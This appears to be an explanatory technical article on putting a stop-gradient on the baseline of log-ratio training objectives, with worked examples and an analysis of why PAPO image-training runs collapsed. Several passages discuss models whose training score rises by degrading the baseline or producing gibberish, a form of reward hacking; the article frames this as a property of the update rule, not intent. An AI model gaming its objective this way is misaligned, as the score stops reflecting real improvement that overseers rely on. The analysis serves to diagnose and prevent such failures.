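# Stop-gradient on the baseline of a likelihood-ratio objective: keeping a model from scoring well by getting worse

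## Comparing a prediction made with extra information to one made without it

Some objectives for training language models and other neural networks compare two predictions of the same text, one made with extra information (an instruction, an image, a passage of reasoning) and one, the baseline, made without it. The training score is the gap between the predictions, and a wide gap is supposed to show that the model uses the information. But if the same trainable weights produce both predictions, the gap can also widen because the baseline gets worse. A stop-gradient keeps gradients from flowing through the baseline, which prevents the most direct way this can happen. The technique has no founding paper, and several methods adopt it as one design choice among many.

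### Log-probability and conditioning

Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. To score an existing text, researchers run it through the model and record the probability of the actual next token at each position. They call this teacher forcing because each prediction is based on the true text rather than the model's own earlier predictions.

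Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole text. For long texts the product becomes too small to handle, so practitioners add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The sum is the text's log-probability, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. A text of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 has a probability of 0.1 and a log-probability of −0.69 − 0.22 − 1.39 = −2.30 nats. A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the better the model predicted the text.

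Conditioning means making a prediction with some information given. The probability of text y after context x is written p(y|x), and its probability when the context also contains the information c is written p(y|x,c). A language model can compute both the same way, because c is just more input before y.

### The log-ratio

The quantity at issue is the difference

log p(y|x,c) − log p(y|x).

The first term is the conditioned log-likelihood, and the subtracted term is the baseline. Their difference is called the log-ratio because a difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio.

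Suppose x is a request to write a letter, c is an instruction to be formal, and y is the opening word "Dear". The model gives "Dear" a probability of 0.5 with the instruction and 0.25 without it. The instruction doubles the probability, so the log-ratio is ln 0.5 − ln 0.25 = ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats. If the instruction made no difference, the log-ratio would be zero, and if it lowered the probability from 0.25 to 0.20, the log-ratio would be −0.223. Probabilities of 0.002 and 0.001 also give 0.693 because the log-ratio depends only on the proportion between them, so the log-ratio alone does not show whether the model predicts the text well.

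People train on this quantity for several purposes. *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information Learning to Follow Principles without Preference Labels* (Fränken, Zelikman et al., 2024) trains a model to follow written principles by strengthening the statistical link between the principles in the prompt and the model's responses. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (Wang, Guo et al., 2025) trains a model to use an image by widening the gap between the probability of a response given the full image and its probability given a masked one. *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter et al., 2025) trains a model to write reasoning that helps prediction by rewarding each sampled chain of reasoning for how much it raises the log-probability of the next token.

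*InfoMem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the log-ratio picks out useful information. For each question from the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD, the paper gave a small language model the true passage and two forgeries that kept the style but changed the facts needed for the answer. It scored each passage by the log-ratio of the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in tokens. The true passage had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.977, where 1 would mean that it always came first. The best of three text-similarity scores reached 0.727, and the better of two scores based on the model's attention reached 0.792. However, the result supports the conditioned term more than the difference. The weights stayed fixed during the test, so all three passages for a question shared one baseline, and subtracting it could not change their order.

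Removing the information also requires deciding what to put in its place. An instruction can be left out of the prompt. For images, Wang and colleagues blank out patches, 60 percent of them in one illustration, because random noise on the pixels tends to leave the content recognisable. *Omni-Perception Policy Optimization for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets a share of the video or the audio to zero. A baseline of this kind is the model's response to a damaged input, which may differ considerably from the best possible prediction without the information.

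### When the log-ratio measures information

With exact probabilities the log-ratio has a standard name in information theory, pointwise mutual information. The definition compares how often y and c occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

log [ p(y,c|x) / ( p(y|x) · p(c|x) ) ].

By the chain rule of probability, p(y,c|x) equals p(y|x,c) · p(c|x), so p(c|x) cancels, leaving log p(y|x,c) − log p(y|x). *Temporal Guidance for Large Language Models* (2026) derives this for a single next token, comparing a full context with a reduced one.

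Pointwise mutual information is defined for a single pair of y and c. Its average over all pairs, weighted by how often each occurs, is the mutual information, which measures how much information c provides about y in general. Suppose half of all letter requests come with the formal instruction and half with an informal one, and that formal letters open with "Dear" half the time and informal letters never do. The probability of "Dear" across all requests is then 0.25.

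| Instruction | Opening | Share of cases | Log-ratio (nats) | Share × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| formal | "Dear" | 0.25 | ln(0.5/0.25) = 0.693 | 0.173 |
| formal | anything else | 0.25 | ln(0.5/0.75) = −0.405 | −0.101 |
| informal | "Dear" | 0 | does not occur | 0 |
| informal | anything else | 0.50 | ln(1/0.75) = 0.288 | 0.144 |

The last column adds up to 0.216 nats, the mutual information between instruction and opening. The average cannot be negative, although single cases can be, as in the row with −0.405.

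All of this depends on the baseline of 0.25 being right, and nothing in the arithmetic forces a neural network to produce it. Suppose the network gives "Dear" only 0.10 when the instruction is absent. The log-ratio for a formal letter that opens with "Dear" jumps to ln 5 = 1.609, and the average over all cases rises to 0.308, although the instruction tells exactly as much about the opening as before. The excess of 0.092 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the baseline, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. In general, as long as the conditioned predictions are exact,

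average log-ratio = mutual information + divergence of the baseline from the truth.

Since a divergence is never negative, an inaccurate baseline can only inflate the average.

One response is to compute the baseline from the conditioned predictions. *UpSkill* (2026) conditions a model on one of N numbered "skills" and uses the unweighted average of the N conditioned predictions for each token as the baseline. It treats the resulting reward as an estimate of mutual information. This is correct for the first token of a response but only approximate for later tokens, because the earlier tokens are evidence about which skill produced them, and an exact baseline would give the likelier skills more weight.

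Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, trained one model to predict labels from the inputs and a baseline model to predict them from an empty string, each as well as its architecture allows. They call the average difference in log-probability usable information, because it counts only what a given type of model can extract. For example, encrypting a text doesn't change its mutual information with the label, but a model that can't decrypt the text gains nothing from it.

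Ethayarajh and colleagues measure in bits. One bit equals 0.693 nats, so the formal letter scores exactly one bit. Single cases can again be negative. The sentence "Wash you!", correctly labelled as ungrammatical, scored −4.616 bits because the model with access to the sentence gave the right label a probability about 24 times lower than the model without it. Under their definition, the log-ratio counts as information only if the predictor without the input is the best one available. A training objective that takes its baseline from the current weights does not guarantee this.

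### Gradient ascent, shared weights and the stop-gradient

The weights of a neural network are the adjustable numbers, often billions of them, that determine its predictions. Training changes them by small steps. The gradient of a score lists, for every weight, how fast the score would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient ascent moves all the weights a little in that direction:

θ ← θ + α ∇J(θ),

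where θ stands for the weights, J for the score and α for the step size. If the score is the square of a single weight and the weight is 3, the gradient is 6. A step with α = 0.1 takes the weight to 3.6 and the score from 9 to 12.96.

A stop-gradient, written sg(·), leaves a value unchanged but makes the software treat that value as a constant when computing derivatives. The documentation of JAX, a library for numerical computing, illustrates this with the function x². At x = 3, the function returns 9 with or without the stop-gradient, but the gradient is 6 without it and 0 with it. If x were a model weight, a training step with that zero gradient would leave it unchanged.

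The log-ratio with a stop-gradient on the baseline looks like this in pseudocode:

```
cond  = logprob(theta, y, context = x + c)    # conditioned log-likelihood
base  = logprob(theta, y, context = x)        # baseline
score = cond - sg(base)                       # log-ratio
theta = theta + alpha * gradient(score, theta)
```

The weights are "shared" in that the first two lines run one network, with the same `theta`, on different inputs. The derivative of the log-ratio with respect to these weights is the direct gradient. Without `sg`, the software traces how every weight affects both `cond` and `base`. Adding `sg` leaves the value of `score` unchanged but makes the gradient count only the effect on `cond`.

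The common libraries offer the operator under different names:

```
base = logprob(theta, y, x).detach()                 # PyTorch

with torch.no_grad():                                # PyTorch
    base = logprob(theta, y, x)

base = jax.lax.stop_gradient(logprob(theta, y, x))   # JAX
```

In PyTorch, *torch.Tensor.detach* returns a tensor's value without its link to the record of operations used to compute derivatives. *no_grad* turns off gradient calculation for a whole block of code, which also saves memory. Both lead to the same update when the baseline needs no derivative.

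The same score can thus produce different training updates. JAX's *Higher-order derivatives* gives an example from reinforcement learning. A model learns to estimate the value of a situation by comparing its estimate with a target that includes its estimate for the next situation. For one set of inputs, the gradient is (−1.2, 1.2, −1.2) without a stop-gradient on the target and (1.2, 2.4, −1.2) with it, so the stop-gradient reverses the direction in which the first weight moves. The guide adds that the update with the stop-gradient is not the gradient of any loss function. A plot of the score during training therefore does not necessarily show what the updates are moving the model toward.

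### Two terms with a double meaning

"Likelihood ratio" and "baseline" have another established use in policy-gradient training, a family of methods in which the model samples an output and receives a reward for it. The update makes that output more probable if the reward is positive and less probable if it is negative, in proportion to the reward's size. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, writes the update as the reward, or a quantity derived from it, times the gradient of the output's log-probability.

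The justification takes two steps. With the reward r(y) held fixed for each output y, the average reward is the sum of p(y) · r(y) over all outputs, and its gradient is the sum of r(y) · ∇p(y). Because ∇ log p(y) equals ∇p(y) divided by p(y), the gradient can also take the form

sum over y of p(y) · r(y) · ∇ log p(y).

This is an average over outputs drawn from the model, so a few samples are enough to estimate it. It contains no derivative of the reward. The vector ∇ log p(y) is called the score function, and the whole expression is called the score-function gradient.

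The same expression is also called the "likelihood ratio method". *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) reports that several groups derived it independently in the 1960s, one of them while designing nuclear reactors, and that the name came later from work on queueing systems. Its ratio compares the probability of one output under two slightly different settings of the weights. If a small change in the weights moves the probability of "Dear" from 0.50 to 0.51, with the instruction present both times, the ratio is 1.02. The log-ratio instead keeps the weights fixed and changes the context, which moves the probability from 0.25 without the instruction to 0.50 with it. Wang and colleagues use both kinds of ratio in a single objective and write both as r, so a reader has to check whether the weights or the image differ between numerator and denominator.

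In policy-gradient training, a baseline is a number subtracted from the reward to make the updates less noisy. Suppose a model opens a letter with "Dear" with probability 0.5, given by the logistic function of its single weight. The derivative of the log-probability is then 0.5 for "Dear" and −0.5 for any other opening. Let "Dear" earn a reward of 1 and everything else 0. The update is the reward times the derivative, so it is 0.5 for "Dear" and 0 for any other opening, with an average of 0.25. Now subtract a baseline of 0.5 from every reward. The update becomes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for "Dear" and −0.5 × −0.5 = 0.25 for any other opening, so the average is unchanged and the updates no longer vary between samples.

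A variance-reduction baseline can be any number that does not depend on the sampled output. Subtracting it leaves the expected update unchanged because the score function averages to zero. The baseline in the log-ratio is different because it is part of the definition of the score. Without it, the score would no longer measure what the extra information c contributed.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues use "baseline" in both senses. Their "no-think baseline" is the log-probability of the next token without any reasoning, which they subtract to obtain the reward. Their "group-relative baseline", which reduces variance, is the mean reward of several chains of reasoning sampled for the same context. Suppose the next token has a probability of 0.25 without reasoning, and one sampled chain raises it to 0.5 while another leaves it at 0.25. Subtracting the no-think baseline gives rewards of 0.693 and 0.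 Subtracting their mean, 0.347, which is the group-relative baseline, leaves 0.347 for the helpful chain and −0.347 for the other. The method then doubles both numbers to correct for including each chain's own reward in the mean. The update makes the helpful chain more probable and the other less probable.

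## How the objective rises when the baseline gets worse

Without a stop-gradient, the direct gradient of the log-ratio is the difference of two gradients:

∇ [log p(y|x,c) − log p(y|x)] = ∇ log p(y|x,c) − ∇ log p(y|x).

The conditioned term, ∇ log p(y|x,c), is the gradient of ordinary language-model training. It raises the probability of y when the information c is in the context. The baseline term is the same kind of gradient without c, but its minus sign reverses the effect, so each step lowers the probability of y when c is absent. If y is correct text, such as the next words of a real document, this term trains the model to predict correct text less well. A rise in the log-ratio that comes from a lower baseline rather than a better conditioned prediction is called baseline degradation.

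### Only one side has a ceiling

Like every log-probability, the conditioned log-likelihood cannot exceed zero. In the letter example, if the baseline probability for "Dear" stays at 0.25, even a perfect conditioned prediction gives a log-ratio of only −ln 0.25 = 1.386. But the baseline log-likelihood has no lower bound, so the log-ratio can grow without limit as the baseline probability approaches zero. With the conditioned probability still at 0.5, a baseline of one in a million gives a log-ratio of ln(0.5/0.000001) = 13.1. Wang and colleagues warn that a model may "hack" their image objective, which is also unbounded.

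Methods for measuring mutual information train the baseline in the opposite direction. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) write mutual information as a difference of two entropies. They estimate each entropy by training a predictor to minimise its cross-entropy, which is its average negative log-probability. The baseline is the predictor without the extra information, so it learns to predict as well as it can. Gradient ascent on the log-ratio instead raises the baseline's cross-entropy, which has no upper bound.

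Even a baseline trained to predict well can inflate the estimate. Errors in the conditioned predictions lower the estimate and errors in the baseline raise it, so McAllester and Stratos can't guarantee that it is either an upper or a lower bound. In *ML-PWS*, Reinhardt, Tkačik and ten Wolde (2025) tested this kind of estimator on simulated signals whose true mutual information they could compute. The estimate was too high when the output depended on the input in a strongly nonlinear way, because the baseline network, though trained to be accurate, could produce only bell-shaped distributions for each next value, and the true distributions no longer had that shape.

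### The upward pull fades and the downward push does not

A language model first computes a number for each possible token, called a logit and written z. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_y = exp(z_y) / Σ_j exp(z_j), so log p_y = z_y − log Σ_j exp(z_j).

The derivative of log p_y with respect to the token's own logit z_y is 1 − exp(z_y) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which equals 1 − p_y. Maximizing the log-ratio therefore raises the conditioned logit with a gradient of magnitude 1 − p(y|x,c) and lowers the baseline logit with a gradient of magnitude 1 − p(y|x).

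The pull shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1 to 0.01 as the conditioned probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9 to 0.99. The push grows from 0.75 to 0.9 to 0.99 as the baseline falls from 0.25 to 0.1 to 0.01. Training therefore does little to improve a prediction that is already good, and it pushes the baseline down harder as the baseline gets worse.

Suppose the conditioned probability and the baseline each had a separate logit that could move freely, and training took steps of size 1. After 14 steps, the conditioned probability would rise from 0.5 to 0.93, which adds 0.62 nats to the log-ratio. The baseline would fall from 0.25 to about one in 2.2 million, which adds 13.2 nats.

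Other ways of lowering a probability weaken as the probability falls. *Unlikelihood* training, for example, minimises −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of an unwanted token. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) derives the gradient of this penalty with respect to the token's logit, which is p. At a probability of 0.01, the gradient is therefore 0.01, about a hundredth the size of the log-ratio's gradient for a baseline at the same probability.

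Research on machine unlearning shows what happens to a real language model when the push to lower log-probability does not weaken. Unlearning aims to make a model forget certain texts, such as private or copyrighted ones. A simple method is to lower their log-probability by gradient steps, an update with the same form as the baseline term. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, applied this method to a model with 7 billion weights that had learned invented biographies of 200 authors. When they tried to remove 1 percent of the authors, forgetting was best at the sixth gradient step and then got sharply worse, even when they added ordinary training on the biographies to be kept. In a run that removed 5 percent, the model's general usefulness soon dropped to zero and it produced gibberish.

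Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to the gradient staying large for text the model has already forgotten. They prove that, in a simple logistic model, the weights' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps. Their alternative shrinks the gradient once a text has become much less likely than it was at the start, so the distance grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Nothing shrinks the gradient of the log-ratio's baseline term in this way, although training may go differently because the log-ratio also contains the conditioned term.

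The probability taken from y moves to other tokens. The derivative of log p_y with respect to another token's logit is −p_j, so pushing y down raises every other logit in proportion to that token's probability. Suppose that without an instruction the model opens letters with "Hi" 60 percent of the time, "Dear" 25 percent and "Hello" 15 percent. One step of size 1 against "Dear" changes these probabilities to 78.9, 8.5 and 12.6 percent. "Hello" becomes less likely even though its logit rose, because the logit of "Hi" rose more. *SPS* (2026) extends this argument to whole sequences, where pushing down one that is already unlikely concentrates probability on the likeliest one. Baseline degradation can therefore make the model's output without the extra information less varied as well as less accurate.

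### A model with shared weights

In a real network the two logits cannot move independently, because the same weights produce both. The smallest model with this property has two weights, a and b:

p(y|c) = σ(a + b) and p(y) = σ(b),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. The context x is the same throughout and is left out. The weight b affects both predictions, and a counts only when the information is present. With a = ln 3 and b = −ln 3, the conditioned probability is σ(0) = 0.5 and the baseline is 0.25, as in the letter example.

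The derivative of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), so the gradient of the log-ratio is

- for a: 1 − σ(a + b) = 0.5
- for b: [1 − σ(a + b)] − [1 − σ(b)] = σ(b) − σ(a + b) = −0.25.

The conditioned term raises b, the weight that both predictions share, by 0.5, and the baseline term lowers it by 0.75, so training lowers b overall. With a stop-gradient on the baseline, only the increase from the conditioned term would remain. The table shows gradient ascent with steps of size 1.

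| Steps | a | b | Conditioned probability | Baseline | Log-ratio (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.099 | −1.099 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 1.599 | −1.349 | 0.562 | 0.206 | 1.003 |
| 2 | 2.036 | −1.705 | 0.582 | 0.154 | 1.331 |
| 5 | 3.308 | −3.105 | 0.551 | 0.043 | 2.552 |
| 10 | 5.670 | −5.642 | 0.507 | 0.0035 | 4.966 |

The first step raises the log-ratio by 0.310 nats. Of this, ln(0.562/0.500) = 0.117 comes from the improvement in the conditioned prediction, and ln(0.250/0.206) = 0.193, or 62 percent, comes from the baseline getting worse. Over all ten steps the log-ratio rises by 4.273 nats, of which only 0.013 comes from the conditioned prediction.

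The conditioned probability peaks at 0.582 and then drifts back toward 0.5. Its logit is a + b, so its own upward pull acts through both weights, while the baseline's downward push acts only through b. The effects balance when the pull is half as strong as the push. As the baseline approaches zero, the push approaches 1, so they balance at a pull of 0.5, where the conditioned probability is also 0.5. A model whose conditioned probability started at 0.9 would also sink toward 0.5, and its log-ratio would still grow without limit.

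### Damage to the conditioned prediction

The two-weight model understates the possible damage because a can offset much of the fall in b. From the starting point in the table, the conditioned probability never drops below 0.5. If a stays at ln 3 and only b moves, the first step takes the conditioned probability from 0.500 to 0.438 and the baseline from 0.250 to 0.206. Both predictions get worse, but the log-ratio rises from 0.693 to 0.753. As b keeps falling, both probabilities approach zero and the log-ratio approaches ln 3 = 1.099.

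Many weights in a large network could have the same role as *a*, but an update that changes one prediction can also change others. There is some evidence of this from preference training, which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. *ACPO* (2026) attributes drops in the probability of preferred answers to training that never stops lowering the probability of rejected answers, which share tokens with the preferred ones.

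*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, examines such spillover on mathematics problems. On most questions, the model's confidence in correct solutions rose more when it was trained only on those than when training also pushed incorrect solutions down. One question was how many primes below 30 are odd. An incorrect solution listed the primes correctly but left 29 off its list of odd ones, so it counted eight instead of nine. Training penalised the correct list of primes together with the mistake. Penalising incorrect solutions still helped one model with 1.5 billion weights, whose average accuracy on five benchmarks was 41.1 percent with the penalty and 39.8 percent without it.

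Increasing the log-ratio raises the probability of a text in one context and lowers the probability of the same text in another. Spillover therefore seems likely, but its size depends on how differently the network processes the two contexts, and a model with two weights cannot show this.

### When baseline degradation pays

The fault requires three things. First, the network must compute the baseline in a separate pass over the context without c. A baseline computed from the conditioned predictions, such as the average in *UpSkill*, cannot fall if those predictions all stay the same.

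Second, the objective must be able to change the weights behind the baseline. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) uses a log-ratio to avoid bland replies in dialogue. It scores a reply by its log-probability given the user's message, minus λ times its log-probability without the message. A larger λ penalises generic replies more strongly. It applies the score only at test time, to models already trained by ordinary maximum likelihood, so the score can't make the baseline worse. The paper's reason for not training on the score was that each value of λ would have needed a new training run.

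The third condition is that nothing else in training keeps the baseline from getting worse. Ordinary training on the same texts without c, for instance, would pull the baseline back up.

When all three conditions hold, the strength of the effect depends on the gradient on the shared weight, σ(b) − σ(a + b), which is zero if the information makes no difference and becomes more negative the more the information helps. A model that starts by ignoring the information avoids the effect only briefly. With a = 0 and b = −ln 3, the first step raises a to 0.75 and leaves b unchanged. From the second step on, the conditioned probability is above the baseline, so b falls.

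The direction in which the baseline moves also depends on the mix of texts in the data. If a quarter of all letters open with "Dear" and the baseline for "Dear" is exactly 0.25, the updates cancel on average. A letter with "Dear" pushes the logit down by 0.75, and each of the three others pushes it up by 0.25. In general, the average push on the logit equals the baseline minus the true frequency. If the baseline slips to 0.20, the average push is −0.05 and drives it lower, and at 0.30 the push is +0.05 and drives it higher. An accurate baseline is therefore an unstable balance point. Ordinary training has the same balance point with the signs reversed, so it corrects small errors, while the log-ratio amplifies them. For long texts, even this balance does little to stop the baseline from getting worse, because most contexts occur only once in the data, with a single continuation.

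### No intention is needed

Gradient ascent moves each weight in the direction that raises the score, whichever term the rise comes from. The baseline of the two-weight model degrades this way, even though the model is too small to contain a plan or any representation of its score. Words such as "hack" suggest that a model has found a loophole and exploits it, but the baseline can degrade without that.

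A score with no baseline can also rise without any improvement in what it is meant to measure. *PAEC* (Yang, Liu et al., 2026) rewards a model for keeping its predictions varied at important points in its reasoning. The score is a weighted average of entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is, and the weights depend on the model's predictions. Suppose two positions have entropies of 1.0 and 0.2. Changing the weights from equal to 0.9 and 0.1 raises the average from 0.6 to 0.92, although neither entropy has changed. *PAEC* puts a stop-gradient on the weights so that training cannot raise the score this way.

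*Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, an online post, likewise attributes a failure to the update rule. It argues that standard policy-gradient methods can by default get unlimited reinforcement from a single kind of event. If this is right, changing the update would address the problem, and looking for deceptive motives in the model would miss the cause.

### Why the baseline matters in use

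The baseline is also how the model behaves when the prompt lacks the extra information. People who use a model trained to follow written principles will often send prompts that contain none. After the ten steps in the table, a model that, without an instruction, used to open one letter in four with "Dear" would do so in about one in 280. Tests that always include the instruction would not reveal the change.

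*The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) describes a related gap between training and use. It studies a method in which a student model imitates a teacher that sees helpful context, then has to work without that context. The paper proves that the student becomes overconfident, because it copies a certainty that only the missing context could justify. This error differs from baseline degradation, but both appear only when the extra information is gone.

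A worse baseline does less direct harm when its input is rare in practice. Few users will send an image with 60 percent of its patches blanked out, so poor predictions from such images may matter little to them. But because the weights are shared, predictions from intact images can also get worse. The log-ratio also no longer measures how much the model uses the image.

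## What happens when both predictions are trained, and how to recognise it

Wang and colleagues published Perception-Aware Policy Optimization (PAPO), an image-training method, at ICLR in 2026. Models that trained too hard on its objective collapsed into gibberish, and the published details only partly support baseline degradation as the cause.

### The method and its gains

Wang and colleagues trained a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, by rewarding correct final answers. They then read 200 of its wrong answers and attributed 67 percent of them to misreading the image, for example by assigning a length to the wrong side of a triangle. The reward gave no direct credit for reading the image correctly.

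That first model trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question the model samples five responses. A correct final answer earns 1 and any other earns 0, and the group's mean reward is the variance-reduction baseline. PAPO keeps all of this and adds a term based on the ratio

r = π(o|q, I) / π(o|q, I_mask),

where π is the probability under the current weights, o the sampled response, q the question, I the image and I_mask the masked image. The logarithm of r is the log-ratio, and the masked-image prediction is the baseline. The full objective, which training maximises, is

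answer term − β · drift from the starting model + γ · D − η₁ · H − η₂ · H_mask.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the prediction with the full image and the prediction with the masked image, estimated from the sampled response as r − log r − 1. H and H_mask are the entropies of the two predictions. Wang and colleagues call the entropy terms the Double Entropy Loss and use them only in runs that would otherwise be unstable.

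The PAPO experiments used versions of Qwen2.5-VL with 3 and 7 billion weights, trained on ViRL39K, a set of 38,800 questions about mathematics, science, charts and social topics. They also applied PAPO to DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the drift penalty and skips questions whose sampled responses are all right or all wrong. The table gives average accuracy in percent over nine test scores.

| Method and model size | Without PAPO | With PAPO | Mean relative gain per test |
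|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 3 billion | 47.92 | 49.92 | 4.4% |
| GRPO, 7 billion | 58.78 | 61.66 | 4.4% |
| DAPO, 3 billion | 52.40 | 55.24 | 5.5% |
| DAPO, 7 billion | 55.01 | 63.16 | 17.5% |

In all four pairs, the gain was larger on the tests that depend most on the image, as expected if the extra term works as intended. The 17.5 percent gain overstates PAPO's advantage, because the 7-billion DAPO run without PAPO collapsed late in training. When Wang and colleagues added an entropy penalty to that run, its average rose to 62.27, less than one point behind PAPO. The original run's collapse also shows that a model of this size can collapse under reinforcement learning without an image term.

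### The collapse

With GRPO and the 3-billion model, accuracy rose with the weight γ up to 0.02 and then dropped sharply. At 0.04 the average was 34.38, compared with 47.92 for the model without PAPO, and the Double Entropy Loss did not prevent the collapse. The larger model collapsed at a lower weight, 0.02. Blacking out the whole image instead of 60 percent of it made the collapse happen sooner.

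A collapsed model's responses often began on topic and then turned into irrelevant text, numbers or nonsense. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini grade how closely responses related to their questions, and the collapsed 7-billion-parameter model scored about 18 percent lower than the model trained with GRPO alone. The divergence between its predictions with full and masked images also varied 8.4 times as much from token to token. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned to raise the divergence by producing unpredictable sequences.

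Average accuracy can miss a collapse. One 7-billion-parameter model trained with a weak Double Entropy Loss collapsed late in training but still averaged 59.35, slightly above plain GRPO's 58.78. Its higher average came from one counting test, on which it scored 92.50 and plain GRPO scored 73.94. Without that test, the collapsed model averages 55.2 and plain GRPO averages 56.9.

Wang and colleagues tried four remedies on the 7-billion model at γ = 0.02:

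| Addition to the run | Effect on the collapse | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model | prevented | 60.42 |
| Entropy penalty on the full-image prediction | prevented | 61.12 |
| Entropy penalty on the masked-image prediction | only delayed | – |
| Both entropy penalties | prevented | 61.66 |

The penalty on the masked-image prediction was the only remedy that failed. This counts against baseline degradation only if the penalty could change that prediction, which depends on the code. If it could, the penalty should have helped more than the other remedies, because under baseline degradation the masked-image prediction is the part going wrong.

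### Whether gradients reach the masked-image prediction

In the published formula, both predictions are trained, since both depend on the trained weights and neither has a stop-gradient. The code appears to work differently. According to a note on the entropy terms in the README of the official repository, *PAPO* (MikeWangWZHL, 2025), the masked-image penalty should in theory require a fresh pass over the masked input during the update. By default, the code skips this pass and reuses log-probabilities stored before the update. No gradient flows through these stored values, so the effect is the same as a stop-gradient. An optional setting turns on the fresh pass so that the masked log-probabilities affect the gradient, but MikeWangWZHL reports that this made no significant difference to performance.

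The note is about the entropy penalty, but the divergence needs the same masked log-probabilities, so it probably uses the same stored values. The timings fit this inference only loosely. Wang and colleagues attribute the added time mainly to one extra forward pass, which took 48.8 of the 67.2 extra seconds per step for the smaller model but only 49.7 of 108.6 for the larger one. The README describes the code when the note was written, which may differ from the code used for the published runs.

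If the published runs did use the default, the entropy penalty on the masked-image prediction had no gradient, so it was a constant and could not change any update. The delay it seemed to cause in the comparison of remedies would then be due to chance or some other difference between runs, and so would the half-point advantage of two entropy penalties over one. With a gradient, the penalty would directly counter baseline degradation. The entropy enters the objective through the log-probability of the sampled response, so penalising it means raising log π(o|q, I_mask), which is ordinary training of the baseline on the response. The paper prints the entropy without the minus sign it needs. With the printed sign, the penalty would make responses less probable, which is the opposite of its purpose.

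The full-image entropy penalty works whatever the answer to this question, but its success is consistent with more than one cause. The penalty makes responses more probable given the full image, which directly protects the full-image prediction. Because the two predictions share weights, it may also support the masked-image prediction.

### What the divergence estimate pushes the model to do

If Δ is the log-ratio of a single token, then r = e^Δ and the printed estimate is e^Δ − Δ − 1. Its slope with respect to Δ is e^Δ − 1, whereas the plain log-ratio has a slope of 1 everywhere. With the printed estimate, a token with a log-ratio of 6 therefore gets a push about 230 times as strong as one with a log-ratio of 1.

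The printed ratio may be inverted. *MDPO* (2025), a paper on another kind of language model, gives the standard form of this estimator, which John Schulman described in 2020. The estimator uses samples from the trained model to measure how far it has moved from a reference model, and divides the reference probability by the trained one. For PAPO that ratio would be π_mask/π, which gives e^(−Δ) + Δ − 1, with a slope of 1 − e^(−Δ).

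In the letter example, the instruction raises the probability of "Dear" from 0.25 to 0.5, and the divergence between the two predictions is 0.144 nats. The standard estimator averages exactly this value over samples, but the printed one averages 0.190. The README gives no formula for the estimator. *SIVA-RL*, a later method that builds on PAPO, uses the standard direction, so the code may never have contained the printed version.

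| Log-ratio of the token, Δ | Slope as printed | Slope with the standard ratio |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.95 | −19.1 |
| −1 | −0.63 | −1.72 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.72 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 19.1 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 402 | 0.998 |

In both versions the slope is negative when Δ is negative, meaning the image makes a sampled token less likely. Maximising the estimate then makes the token even less likely, which never happens with the plain log-ratio.

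This lets the objective rise even if the baseline never changes. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.5 with the masked image. If its probability with the full image rises to 1, the printed estimate reaches its limit of 0.307. If the full-image probability falls to 0.01 instead, the estimate reaches 2.93, or 45.1 with the standard ratio, and it keeps growing as the probability approaches zero. A stop-gradient on the baseline doesn't prevent this, because it is the full-image prediction that gets worse. Sampling limits the effect somewhat, because the model generates the responses itself and rarely samples an improbable token again, so there are few chances to lower its probability further.

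Even a good estimate of a divergence can have a misleading derivative. *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*, a guide to the reinforcement-learning library verl, describes a setting that keeps the value of this estimator but takes the gradient from a different estimator to avoid bias.

### How far the collapse is baseline degradation

As the 7-billion-parameter model collapsed, Wang and colleagues saw the reward fall and the entropy of both the full-image and the masked-image predictions rise. A growing share of tokens also hit the upper limit that GRPO places on how far one update may raise a probability.

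If they computed those entropy curves from the log-probability of the response, as they did in the loss, the curves are the two terms of the log-ratio with the signs reversed. In that case, both terms fell, as can happen when degrading the baseline also degrades the conditioned prediction. A simpler possibility is that the model was writing more random responses, which are hard to predict with or without the image. Because the text itself changed during training, we can't tell from the curves which explanation is right.

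The divergence is no easier to interpret. Wang and colleagues describe a "drastic decrease" in it at the collapse. Training maximises the divergence, so a real decrease would mean that the run broke down instead of succeeding too well at its objective. But they plot the divergence as a loss, and training software minimises losses, so the curve's sign may be reversed. If it is, the fall shows a growing divergence.

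Accuracy with the intact image is more informative. In the 3-billion-parameter run at γ = 0.04, average accuracy fell from 51.89 to 31.24 on general reasoning tests and from 42.97 to 38.31 on the tests that depend most on the image. If the model had only become worse at predicting from masked images, it would have kept most of its accuracy. This drop and the code's apparent default make damage to the full-image prediction the likelier main cause. Baseline degradation may have contributed, but the published measurements do not establish that it did.

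### Later methods

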